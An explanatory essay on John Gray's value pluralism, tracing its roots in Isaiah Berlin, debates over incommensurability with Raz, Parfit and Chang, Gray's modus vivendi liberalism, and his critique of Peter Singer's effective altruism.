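# John Gray's Value Pluralism and His Case Against Measuring Morality on One Scale

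## Isaiah Berlin's plural values and John Gray's reading of them

John Gray (born 1948) is an English political philosopher who argues that there are many human goods, that they conflict, and that we often cannot determine by reason which should give way. He took the idea from Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), the Oxford historian of ideas, and developed it in two academic books. *Isaiah Berlin* (1995) is a study of Berlin that also presents Gray's own view, and *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) sets out its political consequences. According to a review of the later book in The New York Review of Books, Gray had by then gone from disciple of John Stuart Mill, to ally of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and the Thatcherite right, to critic of global markets. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism (Ep. 198)* (2023) that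 he left academic life in 2007 partly to reach readers outside the universities. In his essays for that wider public, from *Straw Dogs* (2002) to *The New Leviathans* (2023), he attacks the belief in progress and the notion that humans stand apart from other animals.

Gray's argument is part of an old disagreement between value monism and value pluralism. Value monism is the view that all goods are forms of one good, or fit together in one harmonious order. Value pluralism is the view that there are several ultimate goods, which can conflict and are not reducible to one. A monist can grant that people want different things and disagree, and attribute this to ignorance or bad upbringing. The pluralist thinks the goods themselves conflict, so two decent and well-informed people might face the conflict without either having made a mistake.

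Value pluralism is of practical interest largely because it questions whether all values can be measured on one scale. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of well-being or satisfied preferences, provides such a scale by giving every outcome one number, so that any two outcomes can be ranked. If a city can afford either to open a clinic or to save its medieval cathedral from collapse, the utilitarian asks how much well-being each would bring and assumes there is an answer, though it may be hard to find. The pluralist suspects that for some choices of this kind, no single number can represent the value of each outcome.

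Effective altruism and longtermism, which are more recent, also rely heavily on comparisons like these. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good, for instance by comparing what the same donation would achieve at different charities. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters point out that future people may vastly outnumber the living, so a slight improvement in their prospects could matter a great deal. Neither strictly requires utilitarianism, but both need some way to weigh very different goods against each other, which is difficult if Gray's pluralism is right.

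### Why Berlin thought a perfect society incoherent

Berlin made his best-known case for pluralism in 1958, in his inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford. The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* calls the lecture his most discussed and most contested text. Most of the lecture distinguishes "negative" liberty, or freedom from interference, from "positive" liberty, or being one's own master. Berlin argues for pluralism in the last few pages, under the title "The One and the Many".

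In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin argues against the belief that all the things people have rightly valued must in the end be compatible and may even entail one another. A proof in advance that true values harmonise would settle the question, but Berlin knows of none. He therefore relies on ordinary experience, in which justice conflicts with generosity and public loyalties with private ones, and people must choose between equally ultimate ends.

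Berlin also argues that if achieving some ideals makes it impossible in principle to achieve others, the idea of complete human fulfilment contradicts itself. He writes, "That we cannot have everything is a necessary, not a contingent, truth." A perfect society is then logically impossible. More wealth would not bring it nearer, and neither would better people, since Berlin holds that there would be no clear-cut answers even in an ideal world of wholly good and rational men.

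"Necessary" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from experience, but it is plausible because some goods exclude one another by their content. The Greek hero's pride is a sin in the Christian saint, and no amount of extra time or money would let one person be both at once. Michael Walzer, reviewing Gray's 1995 book in The New York Review of Books, allows that someone might be a hero first and convert later, but points out that this would not combine the two into one better life. Other conflicts on Berlin's list look more like ordinary scarcity. A richer state might well ease the conflict between efficient organisation and individual liberty.

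Berlin thought that belief in a final harmony of values had led to people's deaths, because anyone certain that such harmony lies ahead can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. His list of the ideals for which individuals have been sacrificed includes "the happiness of future generations" alongside justice, progress and the liberation of a nation or class. Near the end, he also writes that supposing all values have a place on one scale means treating moral decision as "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

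That last remark is a separate thesis that the argument about perfection does not establish. David Gordon makes this point in *The Limits of Pluralism* (1996), a hostile review of Gray from the free-market right, published in The Mises Review. Someone can believe in a best life without believing that it contains every good. Aristotle arguably placed contemplation above all other activities without supposing that a contemplative could also be a general. Similarly, a utilitarian can agree that no society will ever hold all good things and still rank possible societies by the total good in each. Berlin's argument counts against the hope of having every good. To rule out a ranking, a pluralist must also show that the conflicting goods have no common measure.

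### Three levels of conflict

In his account of Berlin, Gray tries to identify exactly where that lack of a measure occurs. He does this in two pages of *Isaiah Berlin*, which are reproduced in Radamisto's blog post *Isaiah Berlin by John Gray* (2011). His key term, "incommensurable", means having no common unit of measurement; whether incommensurable goods can still be compared is disputed.

Conflict arises first among the ultimate values of a single morality. Gray's examples from liberal societies are conflicts between liberty and equality, and between fairness and welfare. Gordon gives the example of a law that taxes people to support the poor, where the good of helping the poor conflicts with each person's claim to dispose of his own income. Gray claims that such goods conflict by nature and that there is no higher standard for deciding between them.

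Gray argues that pursuing as much as possible of a single value, such as liberty, does not avoid conflicts between values, because that value itself divides. Freedom of information and privacy are both liberties, and a newspaper that prints a minister's medical records exercises the first at the expense of the second. Equality likewise divides into equality of opportunity and equality of outcome, since people with equal opportunities can still end up with unequal results. If Gray is right, "maximise liberty" is an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify how much each liberty counts. This seems to be the most useful part of his scheme, because it applies even to people who thought they had avoided the problem by being monists about one political good.

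The remaining kind of conflict is between whole cultures. Some excellences can develop only within a particular social structure, so when two structures cannot coexist, neither can the excellences that depend on them. The virtues of a warrior aristocracy, for example, need warriors, followers and an enemy, and will not survive in a monastery or a commercial republic. A person born into one of these societies will find the others' ideals hard to achieve and may grow up regarding some of them as vices.

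### Objective pluralism and the charge of relativism

Gray notes that readers most easily mistake this last kind of conflict for relativism, which he defines as the view that values are always internal to particular cultural traditions and beyond rational criticism. He denies that Berlin held this view. In a line that The Mises Review quotes, Gray calls Berlin's theory "a species, not of relativism or skepticism, but of objective pluralism".

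Gray's account is meant to distinguish value pluralism from relativism in two ways. He holds that a way of life doesn't get its value from the person who chooses it. The monastic life and the military life are both good, including for people who take up neither, so choosing between them can involve loss. A thoroughgoing relativist has less to regret, because on his view the goods of the life he turned down were good only by someone else's standards.

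Gray also holds that some goods and evils are universal. *Pluralismo de valores, liberalismo y modus vivendi en la teoría política* (Rodríguez-Fontenla, 2021) traces this view through his academic work. Because humans share a common nature, certain evils, such as violence, are evils everywhere, and Gray gives these more weight than the universal goods. Ways of life can therefore be better or worse depending on how well they secure the goods and prevent the evils, and one that disregards them is defective. No way of life is best, however, because the universal goods and evils conflict with one another and take different forms in different settings. Rodríguez-Fontenla calls the resulting comparison *borrosa* (blurred). It is enough to condemn a tyranny, but not to decide whether a Benedictine or a Spartan lives better.

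Gray made remarks in 2023 that seem at first to contradict the claim that values are objective. When Cowen asked what he would give his life for, Gray replied that this was wholly relative to the agent, and that he would do it only for someone or something he loved. He added that values are not Platonic, meaning they do not exist in a realm independent of human beings. He called them "projections of the human world, or at least of the living world", and said that other animals have needs and values too.

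Whether this fits the earlier view depends on what "objective" means. In 2023 Gray denies that values exist apart from all living things, but his pluralism of the 1990s never required that they do. It required values that do not depend on what a given person or culture believes, and facts about what creatures need can provide them. Torture, for example, is bad for a human being whatever the local customs are. Rodríguez-Fontenla cites a description of Berlin's universal values as a kind of natural law without metaphysical foundations, and thinks it suits Gray as well. The comment about dying for what one loves is also consistent with the earlier view, since it concerns one man's reasons for acting and does not settle what is good.

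The word "projections" is awkward here. Philosophers commonly use it for the idea that minds cast their own attitudes onto a world that contains no value. This idea raises little difficulty for pain or hunger, because every human being would project much the same thing, but it is harder to apply to the excellences of particular cultures. If Spartan courage is a Spartan projection and monastic humility a monastic one, it becomes hard to say what makes both really good beyond the fact that each has had its admirers, and that is close to the relativism Gray rejected. So although the remark fits his universal minimum, it fits badly with the rest of his view. It was also a passing comment in a conversation about something else, so it would be unwise to build a theory of value on it.

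### A liberalism of rival goods

Gray calls Berlin's politics agonistic liberalism, from the Greek *agon*, a contest. In *Isaiah Berlin* he contrasts it with two more familiar kinds of liberal theory. Mill defends liberty because people who may think, speak and experiment as they like tend to live better, so liberal principles serve as strategies for promoting general well-being. John Rawls, who wrote *A Theory of Justice*, presents liberal principles as terms of cooperation that people could rationally accept even though they share no full conception of the good life. Both give reason the deciding role, whereas in Gray's reading of Berlin, freedom is valuable because reason cannot settle every conflict between values.

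In his review, Walzer cites an example from Jean-Paul Sartre that illustrates the idea. A young man in occupied France must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the Resistance. On Gray's reading of Berlin, both claims on him are genuine, and no calculation or principle ranks them. He has to make what Gray calls a radical choice, one that no criteria can settle. On this view, the freedom to make such choices matters because people keep facing them.

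This argument shows that somebody must choose, but not who. A government that decided for the young man would also be making a radical choice, and pluralism alone does not show why his choice should prevail over the government's. Berlin's attack on final solutions helps somewhat, since it removes a favourite excuse for coercion, but it does not establish a right to liberty. Liberty is also only one of the competing goods. Gray accepts this and concludes that liberal institutions "can have no universal authority". In *Two Faces of Liberalism* he turns instead to modus vivendi, terms of peaceful coexistence among ways of life with different conceptions of the good.

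### Did Berlin hold this view?

Berlin remained a liberal all his life, and several of the first reviewers of Gray's book doubted that he would recognise himself in it. In *Singular praise for a pluralist* (Times Higher Education, 1995), Robert Wokler complained that Gray had separated Berlin's pluralism from his liberalism, and noted that Gray conceded Berlin might hesitate to accept the result. Walzer wrote that the book gives what Berlin would have said "had he been someone else with Isaiah Berlin's opinions". According to The New York Review of Books, Berlin was decidedly surprised that Gray cast him as "the Nietzsche of All Souls" (All Souls was Berlin's Oxford college).

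Gray had still found a real difficulty. George Crowder, who had published a similar criticism in 1994, explained it in an interview with Ambrosi (2007), *Berlin, liberalism in the face of diversity*. Berlin's liberalism ranks individual liberty and toleration above other values in general, but his pluralism seems to rule out any such general ranking. Berlin and the philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Crowder's original article in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994). They thought it unhelpful to ask whether one doctrine formally entails the other, and recommended looking at the many historical and political links between them. Walzer gives the example of Europe after the Reformation, where living alongside people of other faiths taught some Europeans toleration. That is a fair reply to anyone who says the two views cannot coexist, but it gives less help to a liberal who wants to tell a non-liberal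 society that it ought to change.

Riley (2001), in *Interpreting Berlin's Liberalism*, tries to reconcile Berlin's pluralism with his liberalism. On this reading, reason is too weak to settle conflicts between incommensurable values, but strong enough to discover that a minimum core of equal rights matters far more than anything competing with it. Berlin's lecture gives this some support. It speaks of pluralism "with the measure of 'negative' liberty that it entails", which is more than Gray's reading allows. It also says that liberty must be weighed against equality, security and happiness, which would be odd advice if every choice among them were groundless. Walzer also rejects the claim that such choices are groundless, because people can have good reasons for a decision without having conclusive ones. He notes that Gray himself, later in the book, accepts reasonable trade-offs between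 conflicting goods. Gray can point to other sentences in the lecture. Berlin concedes that the ideal of free choice among ends may be only the late fruit of a declining capitalist civilisation, and adds that principles are no less sacred because their permanence isn't guaranteed. This is close to the position Gray gives him, a liberalism that its holders stand by without claiming it for all mankind.

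Gray's book is therefore a lopsided portrait of Berlin, and its hard conclusions about liberalism are best treated as Gray's own. They depend heavily on what he takes incommensurability to involve. The Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit objected to that part of the reading before the book came out. In *Isaiah Berlin*, Parfit (1991) argued that Gray had confused the lack of a precise common scale with the impossibility of comparison, and that Berlin had asserted only the first.

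## What it means for goods to have no common scale, and what follows for politics

Whether Parfit was right depends on what a common scale requires. To place every career, policy or way of life on a single scale of value, we need a function v that gives each option x a real number v(x), such that x is better than y exactly when v(x) > v(y). Two options with the same number are equally good. This is a modest requirement, because it concerns only the order of the options. A utilitarian who adds up well-being across people also needs the gaps between numbers to be meaningful, as they are on the Celsius scale, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 17 to 27. The utilitarian's scale is therefore impossible if no function v can even order the options correctly.

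Gray (1998), in *Onde os pluralistas e os liberais se separam*, the Portuguese translation of an essay on where pluralists and liberals part company, concedes that a theorist can always construct a measure on which very different goods trade against each other. He objects that such theories resolve our dilemmas by dissolving or damaging the goods that cause them. He thinks a theory of ethics should find coherence where it exists and not invent it. The question is therefore whether any such measure exactly matches the judgements of better and worse that we have good reason to keep.

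### Raz's test

Joseph Raz, an Oxford legal philosopher who strongly influenced Gray, gave the best-known argument that sometimes no v does. In an example from his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, a person could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. That might be because they are equally good, and the way to check is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose the clarinettist would play in a somewhat better orchestra. This beats the original musical career, but it does not seem to beat the legal one. (Raz improves the legal career instead, which makes no difference to the logic.)

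Call the legal career L, the musical career M and the improved musical career M+. No v can fit all three judgements:

1. Neither L nor M is better than the other, so neither number is larger, and v(L) = v(M).
2. M+ is better than M, so v(M+) > v(M).
3. It follows that v(M+) > v(L), which would make M+ better than L, and it is not.

The logic is sound, so a critic has to reject one of the judgements. One option is to say that either law or music really is better, but we can't tell which. A slightly better orchestra would then not settle the choice, because we are so unsure about the rest. This is surely true of many career choices, since a student of twenty knows little about either life. It is less convincing about people who have tried both. Gray's example is someone who gives up a life of action and adventure for one of contemplation, and who may look back and find nothing wrong with the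 life he left.

The Oxford philosopher John Broome has defended another option, that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Counting a man's hairs won't settle whether he is bald if he is a borderline case, and it may likewise be neither true nor false that the law is the better career. This avoids the contradiction, because it is then no longer strictly true that neither career is better. But it is little help to anyone who hopes to calculate the answer, because there would be many acceptable ways to assign the numbers, and some would put the law first while others would put music first.

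Gray did not use the test consistently. In *Isaiah Berlin* he adopted Raz's definition, quoted in The Mises Review, that two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, another option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Three years later, in a footnote to the 1998 essay, he wrote that he had to revise this view, having come to think that incommensurability can carry over from one pair to the next. On this revised view, if the life of a nurse in a leper hospital is incommensurable with that of a sensible bon vivant, and the bon vivant's life is incommensurable with that of a creative artist like Gauguin, then the nurse's life and Gauguin's are incommensurable too.

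That may be true of these three lives, but it can't be true in general. In Raz's example, M+ is incommensurable with L, and L with M, yet M+ is plainly better than M. If "neither is better" always carried over in Gray's way, any finite list of options could be sorted into layers numbered from worst to best, which would be a single scale. The failure to carry over distinguishes incommensurable options from tied ones, so Gray was backing away from the part of Raz's argument that he most needed.

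In *Two Faces of Liberalism*, Gray calls Aeschylus, Shakespeare and Samuel Beckett supremely great dramatists whose work we cannot rank. The free-market critic David Gordon, reviewing the book in *A Totalism of His Own* (Mises Review, 2001), objects that the three might just be roughly equal (though he thinks Beckett a minor playwright), and that Gray neglects the special pattern that would show otherwise. The criticism is fair, but an example easily supplies the pattern. If Beckett had improved one weak scene, someone who could not rank him against Shakespeare before would hardly say that Beckett was now the better dramatist.

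Gordon also accuses Gray of a gross fallacy for writing that two incommensurable goods may each be commensurate with other goods, but Gordon misreads Raz's test. He takes it to mean that no third option can be comparable with both goods. Raz requires only that some option could exist that is comparable with one and not the other, so many other options can still be worse than both. Gray's example is the life of a drug addict, which he judges poorer than both the nurse's and the bon vivant's.

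### Imprecise equality

The addict example also matters for Parfit's objection, which appeared in the Times Literary Supplement. Parfit held that two writers from different traditions can be in the same league even if neither is better and they are not exactly equal. He called this imprecise equality, and both writers can still be clearly better than lesser ones. He thought that Gray had left no room for such judgements, or for saying that one tradition or period might show progress or decline relative to another.

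The history of the word supports Parfit's view. Ruth Chang, a philosopher whom Parfit taught, recalls in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that the Pythagoreans found no unit of length that measures both the side and the diagonal of a square. This is the original case of incommensurability, yet the diagonal is still longer than the side. Chang also gives a more ordinary example. Achieving a lifetime's goal does far more for your life than a gourmet meal does, but it would be silly to say that it does 6.4 times as much.

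Parfit had his own version of Raz's case, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a poet and a novelist compete for a literary prize and neither is the worse writer. If a poet slightly better than the first then enters, he is not necessarily better than the novelist. Raz concludes from such cases that the candidates cannot be compared. Parfit thinks they can be, but that the comparison is inherently rough. He later insisted that the roughness would remain "if we knew the full facts", so it comes from neither ignorance nor vague language.

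A small calculation shows how we can compare many options without being able to rank them all. In this example, Raz's lawyer scores 3 out of ten for creative satisfaction and 8 for usefulness to others. The clarinettist scores 8 and 3, the clarinettist in the better orchestra 9 and 3, and an incompetent lawyer 0 and 4. We assume that the two goods have no exact rate of exchange, but that reasonable rates range from counting usefulness double to counting satisfaction double.

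| Career | Total if usefulness counts double | Total if satisfaction counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 19 | 14 |
| Music | 14 | 19 |
| Music, better orchestra | 15 | 21 |
| Incompetent law | 8 | 4 |

The better orchestra beats the original musical career at either rate, but neither musical career beats the law at both. The incompetent lawyer comes last at both, even though he is slightly more useful than the clarinettist. Someone would have to count usefulness more than eight times as heavily as satisfaction to place him above the original musical career. Gray would probably distrust the scores, since he thinks that each good contains rival goods of its own. But adding more goods to the table would only leave more pairs unranked, without making the incompetent lawyer's career a serious candidate for the best.

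Gray's 1995 book can be read as holding the view that Parfit attacked. The New York Review of Books notes that Gray begins his analysis with Raz's statement that incommensurable values "cannot be the subject of comparison". By 1998 Gray had narrowed this claim considerably. He still denied that anyone can compare the nurse's life with the bon vivant's, but he allowed comparisons of either with other lives. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* he adds that there may be good reasons to prefer one incommensurable good to another. Parfit's main point, that we can rank the great above the poor, is compatible with all of this.

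Gray and Parfit would still disagree about whether any relation of value holds between the nurse and the bon vivant. Chang has an argument that could count against Gray's view. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that runs from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Since Gray ranks the bon vivant above the addict, one could build a similar series from the addict's life up to the nurse's. But the same reasoning from small steps can be used to reach the false conclusion that no man is bald, so Chang's argument is suggestive at best. She concludes that such pairs are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

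Parfit's diagnosis works less well for friendship and money. Raz considers someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave his spouse for a month. The indignation reflects a belief that companionship has no price, and Raz thinks holding that belief is part of being capable of companionship. Gray argues similarly that a friend who charges for his company is no friend, and that a country where people can buy verdicts has no justice. He also argues that conventions can create incommensurability for the better. When abolitionists outlawed slavery, they helped to make persons and property incommensurable, so that nobody could sell a human being even with that person's consent.

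Gray says this doesn't make friendship infinitely more valuable than money. A man who takes a job abroad and loses touch with his friends may be acting wrongly, but he has not swapped a priceless thing for a worthless one. The convention only forbids a sale, and Gray's argument needs more than that, because someone can refuse to sell a good and still weigh it against others. A judge who would never take a bribe can still have a view on how much of the public budget should go to courts and how much to hospitals.

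Someone who can score every option on one scale can simply choose the option with the highest number. Without a complete ranking, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person can adopt the weaker rule of choosing any option that is not worse than another. This rule permits some foolish sequences. The clarinettist could switch to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first, and the rule would allow each switch. Broome answers that in choosing music over the law she also decided against any worse legal career, so she should stick to music unless she disowns that choice. A pluralist therefore has to give past decisions some weight. Gray similarly argues that the best way for a society to settle a conflict of goods depends partly on its history.

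### From rival goods to rival regimes

Gray's politics in *Two Faces of Liberalism* amounts to a partial ranking of regimes. Some are better than others, and some are thoroughly illegitimate, but none is the model for the rest. In the 1998 essay he compares an illiberal regime that restricts the press but where nobody is malnourished with a liberal one that has an underfed minority. He thinks it may be impossible to judge either better than the other.

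In *Two Faces of Liberalism*, Gray finds two philosophies within the liberal idea of toleration. In the first, toleration is a means to rational agreement on the best way of life, and its adherents put up with other ways of life while regretting that they exist. In the second, human beings can flourish in many ways of life, so this variety is no cause for regret. Gray wants liberals to give up the search for agreement and pursue modus vivendi. He writes that "we do not need common values in order to live together in peace," but he thinks we do need common institutions under which people with different values can live.

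The incommensurability of some goods doesn't by itself show that liberal regimes aren't best. Gordon points out that something might outrank both members of an incommensurable pair. For example, neither of two illiberal regimes might be better than the other, but a liberal regime could still be better than both. So Gray also needs an argument against the idea that liberal principles identify the best regime. His most developed argument of this kind concerns John Rawls.

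In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls held that each person should have the greatest liberty compatible with the same liberty for everyone. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that no one can say which arrangement contains the most liberty without first deciding how much the interests behind each liberty matter. Rawls then gave up this principle and proposed a list of basic liberties, each limited so that it is compatible with the others. Gray argues that limiting them raises the same problem. Some Catholic, Muslim and Orthodox Jewish schools may want to refuse to employ gay teachers and can appeal to freedom of association, while the teachers can appeal to freedom from discrimination. Whoever draws the line between these liberties is deciding whose interest matters more. If there is no common scale for such interests, reasonable people may draw the line in different places.

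Gray makes a parallel argument against Robert Nozick, who treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, however great the benefit. Even these limits must protect some interests over others before they can forbid anything in particular.

This is a strong objection to the belief that one constitution is uniquely right, but a weaker one to liberalism, because all the reasonable ways of drawing the line might be liberal. Democracies already differ over hate speech and religious schools, and most people would not say that only one of them is a liberal state. Gray needs actual examples to show that some illiberal regimes are just as legitimate. Alan Ryan, in The New York Review of Books, quotes one from the book. Singapore allows full freedom of belief and worship but forbids missionary work, and Gray suggests that this may partly explain why it has avoided religious strife better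 than some liberal regimes. Even if he is right, a defender of liberalism could reply that one illiberal rule with one good effect is little evidence that the whole regime is as legitimate as a liberal one.

In *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, George Crowder (1998) accepts that Gray's argument has force against some traditional defences of liberalism but thinks Gray exaggerates its reach against more recent ones. He challenges Gray's move from goods to whole societies, arguing that incommensurable values do not make whole forms of life absolutely incommensurable. In the table above, for example, the incompetent lawyer's career and the clarinettist's contain different goods in different amounts, but the lawyer's is still worse.

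Gray can accept much of this, since his universal goods and evils already make some ways of life better than others. Slavery and genocide, for instance, make a worthwhile life impossible for their victims. He and Crowder disagree about how far such comparisons go. They are enough to condemn a slave state, but it is much less clear that they rank every liberal society above every decent illiberal one, and Crowder's point about forms of life does not by itself show that they do.

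Crowder makes the bolder suggestion that pluralism could itself give liberalism a rational basis. One natural argument is that if many goods are genuine, a society in which people are free to pursue more of them has an advantage. Gray answers in *Isaiah Berlin* that liberal societies tend to push non-liberal ways of life to the margins, so a wide choice within each society may leave fewer kinds of society in the world. Michael Walzer discusses this answer in his review of the book and observes that diversity is at risk either way. If fundamentalist parents can't control what their children see and learn, their way of life may die out, and if they can, everyone else lives under less liberal rules. An appeal to diversity therefore doesn't settle the matter in favor of either Gray or Crowder.

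### Does modus vivendi put peace first?

Readers may suspect that modus vivendi still depends on ranking goods. If no good outranks the others in general, why should politics aim at peaceful coexistence instead of justice or piety? Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, calls this kind of difficulty the "priority problem" and thinks it undermines most attempts to base a politics on pluralism. Berlin runs into it when he gives liberty a special place. In Bourke's view, Gray criticises liberals for their priorities but then reintroduces priorities in his own theory.

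Gray calls both peace and justice universal goods and says that neither has automatic priority, so the claims of justice may sometimes override the immediate needs of peace. He disagrees with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher of civil order, who treated violent death as the supreme evil. Gray argues that lifelong malnutrition may be as great an obstacle to a good life.

But if peace has no priority, Gray needs some other reason to make coexistence the aim. The most promising one is that peace serves interests which nearly all ways of life share, so almost everyone has some reason to seek terms with their neighbours. A monk and a stockbroker may agree on very little, but a civil war would probably ruin them both. Each can value peace for his own reasons without placing it above what he cares about most. This defence fits well with Gray's view that values serve human needs,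 and it doesn't require a common scale.

Gray's modus vivendi, the pursuit of peaceful coexistence, is less help in deciding what the terms of peace should be. Gray describes disputes over land that one community took unjustly and another has since worked for generations. Both communities have an interest in peace, but only the present occupants want a peace that leaves them where they are. Gray's universal minimum excludes terms that include slavery or genocide. Within that limit, a government that only wants to avoid bloodshed will often favour whoever already holds the land, and the dispossessed can reasonably say that it has ranked peace above justice in their case.

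The words "nearly all" are also a problem, because the exceptions probably include the groups most willing to fight. The warriors of the *Iliad* need wars to show their virtues. Gray says that the rivalry between Christianity and Islam rests on a mistake, because each claims to have found the best way of life for everyone, and that the conflict would dissolve if believers accepted pluralism. That may be so, but accepting pluralism would require them to give up a central part of their faith, and this solution is hard to reconcile with his claim that peace needs no common values. If they keep their faith and make peace only because fighting does them too much harm, Gray has the kind of settlement he describes, but it may last only until one side expects to win.

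## Gray's case against maximising the good: his dispute with Peter Singer

Modus vivendi is Gray's advice to governments that face goods they cannot rank. Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian who was teaching at Princeton in 2015, thinks that private donors, at least, can often rank them. Singer helped to inspire effective altruism, and his book *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) defends the movement. Gray (2015) reviewed the book harshly in *How and how not to be good*, written for The New York Review of Books.

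Singer's book describes people who apply arithmetic to their own lives. Zell Kravinsky, a property millionaire, gave away almost his whole fortune and then donated a kidney to a stranger. He reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his life four thousand times more than the stranger's. Julia Wise used to ask herself in the shop whether she needed an ice cream as much as a poor woman elsewhere needed a vaccination for her child. Singer admires these people, but Gray suggests that a simple-minded theory has deformed their lives. Only some of his arguments against the theory depend on value pluralism.

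### The museum and the cure for blindness

Singer asks how someone should donate $100,000. A museum is planning a new wing that will cost $50 million. If a million people enjoy it each year for fifty years, it will improve 50 million visits. The donor would pay 1/500 of the cost and so could take credit for 100,000 of those visits. The same gift could instead cure 1,000 people of blindness in poor countries, at $100 per person. Singer has no doubt that the cures do more good.

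A better visit costs $1 and a cure costs $100, so each cure the donor gives up buys 100 better visits. To judge which gift does more good, we also need an exchange rate between the two goods, which the costs don't give us. Let r be the number of better visits that together are worth as much as one cure. The museum gift is then worth 100,000/r cures, which is less than 1,000 only if r is greater than 100.

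Gray writes as if Singer thought the sum alone settled the matter, but Singer had already offered a way to estimate r in a talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development* (2013). He imagined that one in every hundred visitors to the new wing would go blind for fifteen years. He decided he would not go, and thought the odds would have to get into the millions before he seriously considered it. If he weighs risks in proportion to their probability, this puts r at a million or so. His verdict would therefore hold even if the figures were far off. If a cure cost $10,000, he would still prefer it to the 10,000 better visits that the money could buy.

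The lottery has its own weaknesses. It shows how one man weighs art against his own sight, and a devoted art lover might accept worse odds. It also concerns risks within a single life, whereas the donor chooses between small benefits to many people and a large benefit to a few others. But that difference probably helps Singer. Skelton (2016), in *The ethical principles of effective altruism*, discusses the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that we should save the larger group just because it is larger. Even Taurek might favour the cures, because he held that people who stand to lose very little should prefer that someone else be spared a much greater loss.

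A pluralist can therefore accept Singer's verdict on the museum. There may be no exact value of r, but if every reasonable value is well above 100, the cures are the better choice at all of them. A pluralist must still reject the idea that there is always an exact rate to find. Gray objects to a world in which relieving suffering always takes priority over aesthetic pleasure, though he never defends the museum as the better cause. He has some reason to worry, since the same comparison would favour cures over every new gallery or concert hall for as long as cheap cures remained available. A utilitarian could answer that one more wing matters much less than the last museum would. In *The logic of effective altruism* (2015), Singer thinks the money that two New York museums spent on extensions would have done more good restoring sight, but he doesn't say the museums should have spent it that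 way, because donors gave it for another purpose.

In the 2013 talk, Singer called the museum an easy example and admitted that choosing between blindness and climate change is much harder, largely because the facts are uncertain. Skelton describes a choice that would stay hard even if we knew the facts. One charity would educate a very large number of children who already have enough food and medicine, and another would feed and treat a smaller number who are malnourished. Even if the schooling would do slightly more good in total, Skelton thinks it might be unfair to pass over the worse-off children. Pluralists need cases like this one, in which reasonable people could weigh the two goods differently and reach opposite answers.

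### Must ethics maximise anything?

Gray's broadest objection is that most people don't think of living ethically as doing the most good. They try to meet their obligations, become better people and avoid acts they consider wrong. When they reason about ethics, they balance several goods against one another, and sometimes there is no single right answer. Gray thinks a good life doesn't have to maximise anything.

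Only the part of Gray's case about balancing goods is pluralist. The claim that we needn't always do the best we can doesn't depend on pluralism. A monist who thinks pleasure is the only good might still say that people who give away a tenth of their income have done enough.

Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, replies directly to Gray in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*. He complains that Gray keeps appealing to what most people think, as if that could refute an argument, and points out that slave drivers also acted in line with the opinion of their time. This is a good reply to anyone who treats common opinion as proof. But Gray also asks what reason people have to give up their convictions to do the most good, and Singer owes him an answer.

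McMahan answers that the case for giving never depended on maximising, so Gray's attack on utilitarianism does not refute it. In a 1972 article, Singer argued from the judgement that we should rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond even if it ruins our clothes. He proposed that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and he concluded that rich people should give far more to the poor.

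A pluralist can accept Singer's principle, because it requires only rough comparisons. A child's life clearly matters more than a pair of shoes. It is less clear that preventing a distant harm always matters more than a person's vocation or last months with a dying parent, and a pluralist could say that the duty to give ends when it would mean sacrificing goods like these. Singer's utilitarian version is much more demanding, and requires people to give until another dollar would hurt them as much as it would help the recipient. By 2015 Singer and his wife were giving away about a third of their income, which he admitted was nowhere near that point.

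Skelton argues that the people in Singer's book don't follow the utilitarian version of effective altruism either. One of them was writing a thesis, practising the guitar and translating Plato's *Cratylus* with its puns intact. Skelton thinks they accept both a duty to help others and a separate reason to care about their own lives, and recommends this combination as a better basis for effective altruism. If that is right, Gray's pluralism is compatible with much of what effective altruists do.

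### Sidgwick's unreconciled principles

Gray's most scholarly argument concerns Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher whom both he and Singer regard as the greatest of the classical utilitarians. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick examined the principles that seem self-evident to reason. One is that each person should aim at the good of all, which Singer quotes in support of effective altruism. But Sidgwick found it equally reasonable for a person to aim at his own greatest good. The two principles conflict whenever helping others requires a real sacrifice, and Sidgwick could find no rational way to choose between them, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason. Skelton recounts in *On Henry Sidgwick's "My Station and Its Duties"* that Sidgwick reportedly told a friend that the first word of his book was "Ethics" and the last was "failure".

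Gray accuses Singer of quoting only the parts of Sidgwick that suit him. This seems a fair complaint about *The Most Good You Can Do*, but Singer had tried elsewhere to resolve Sidgwick's dualism between self-interest and impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) claimed to resolve it in favour of impartiality in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, and they developed the argument in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

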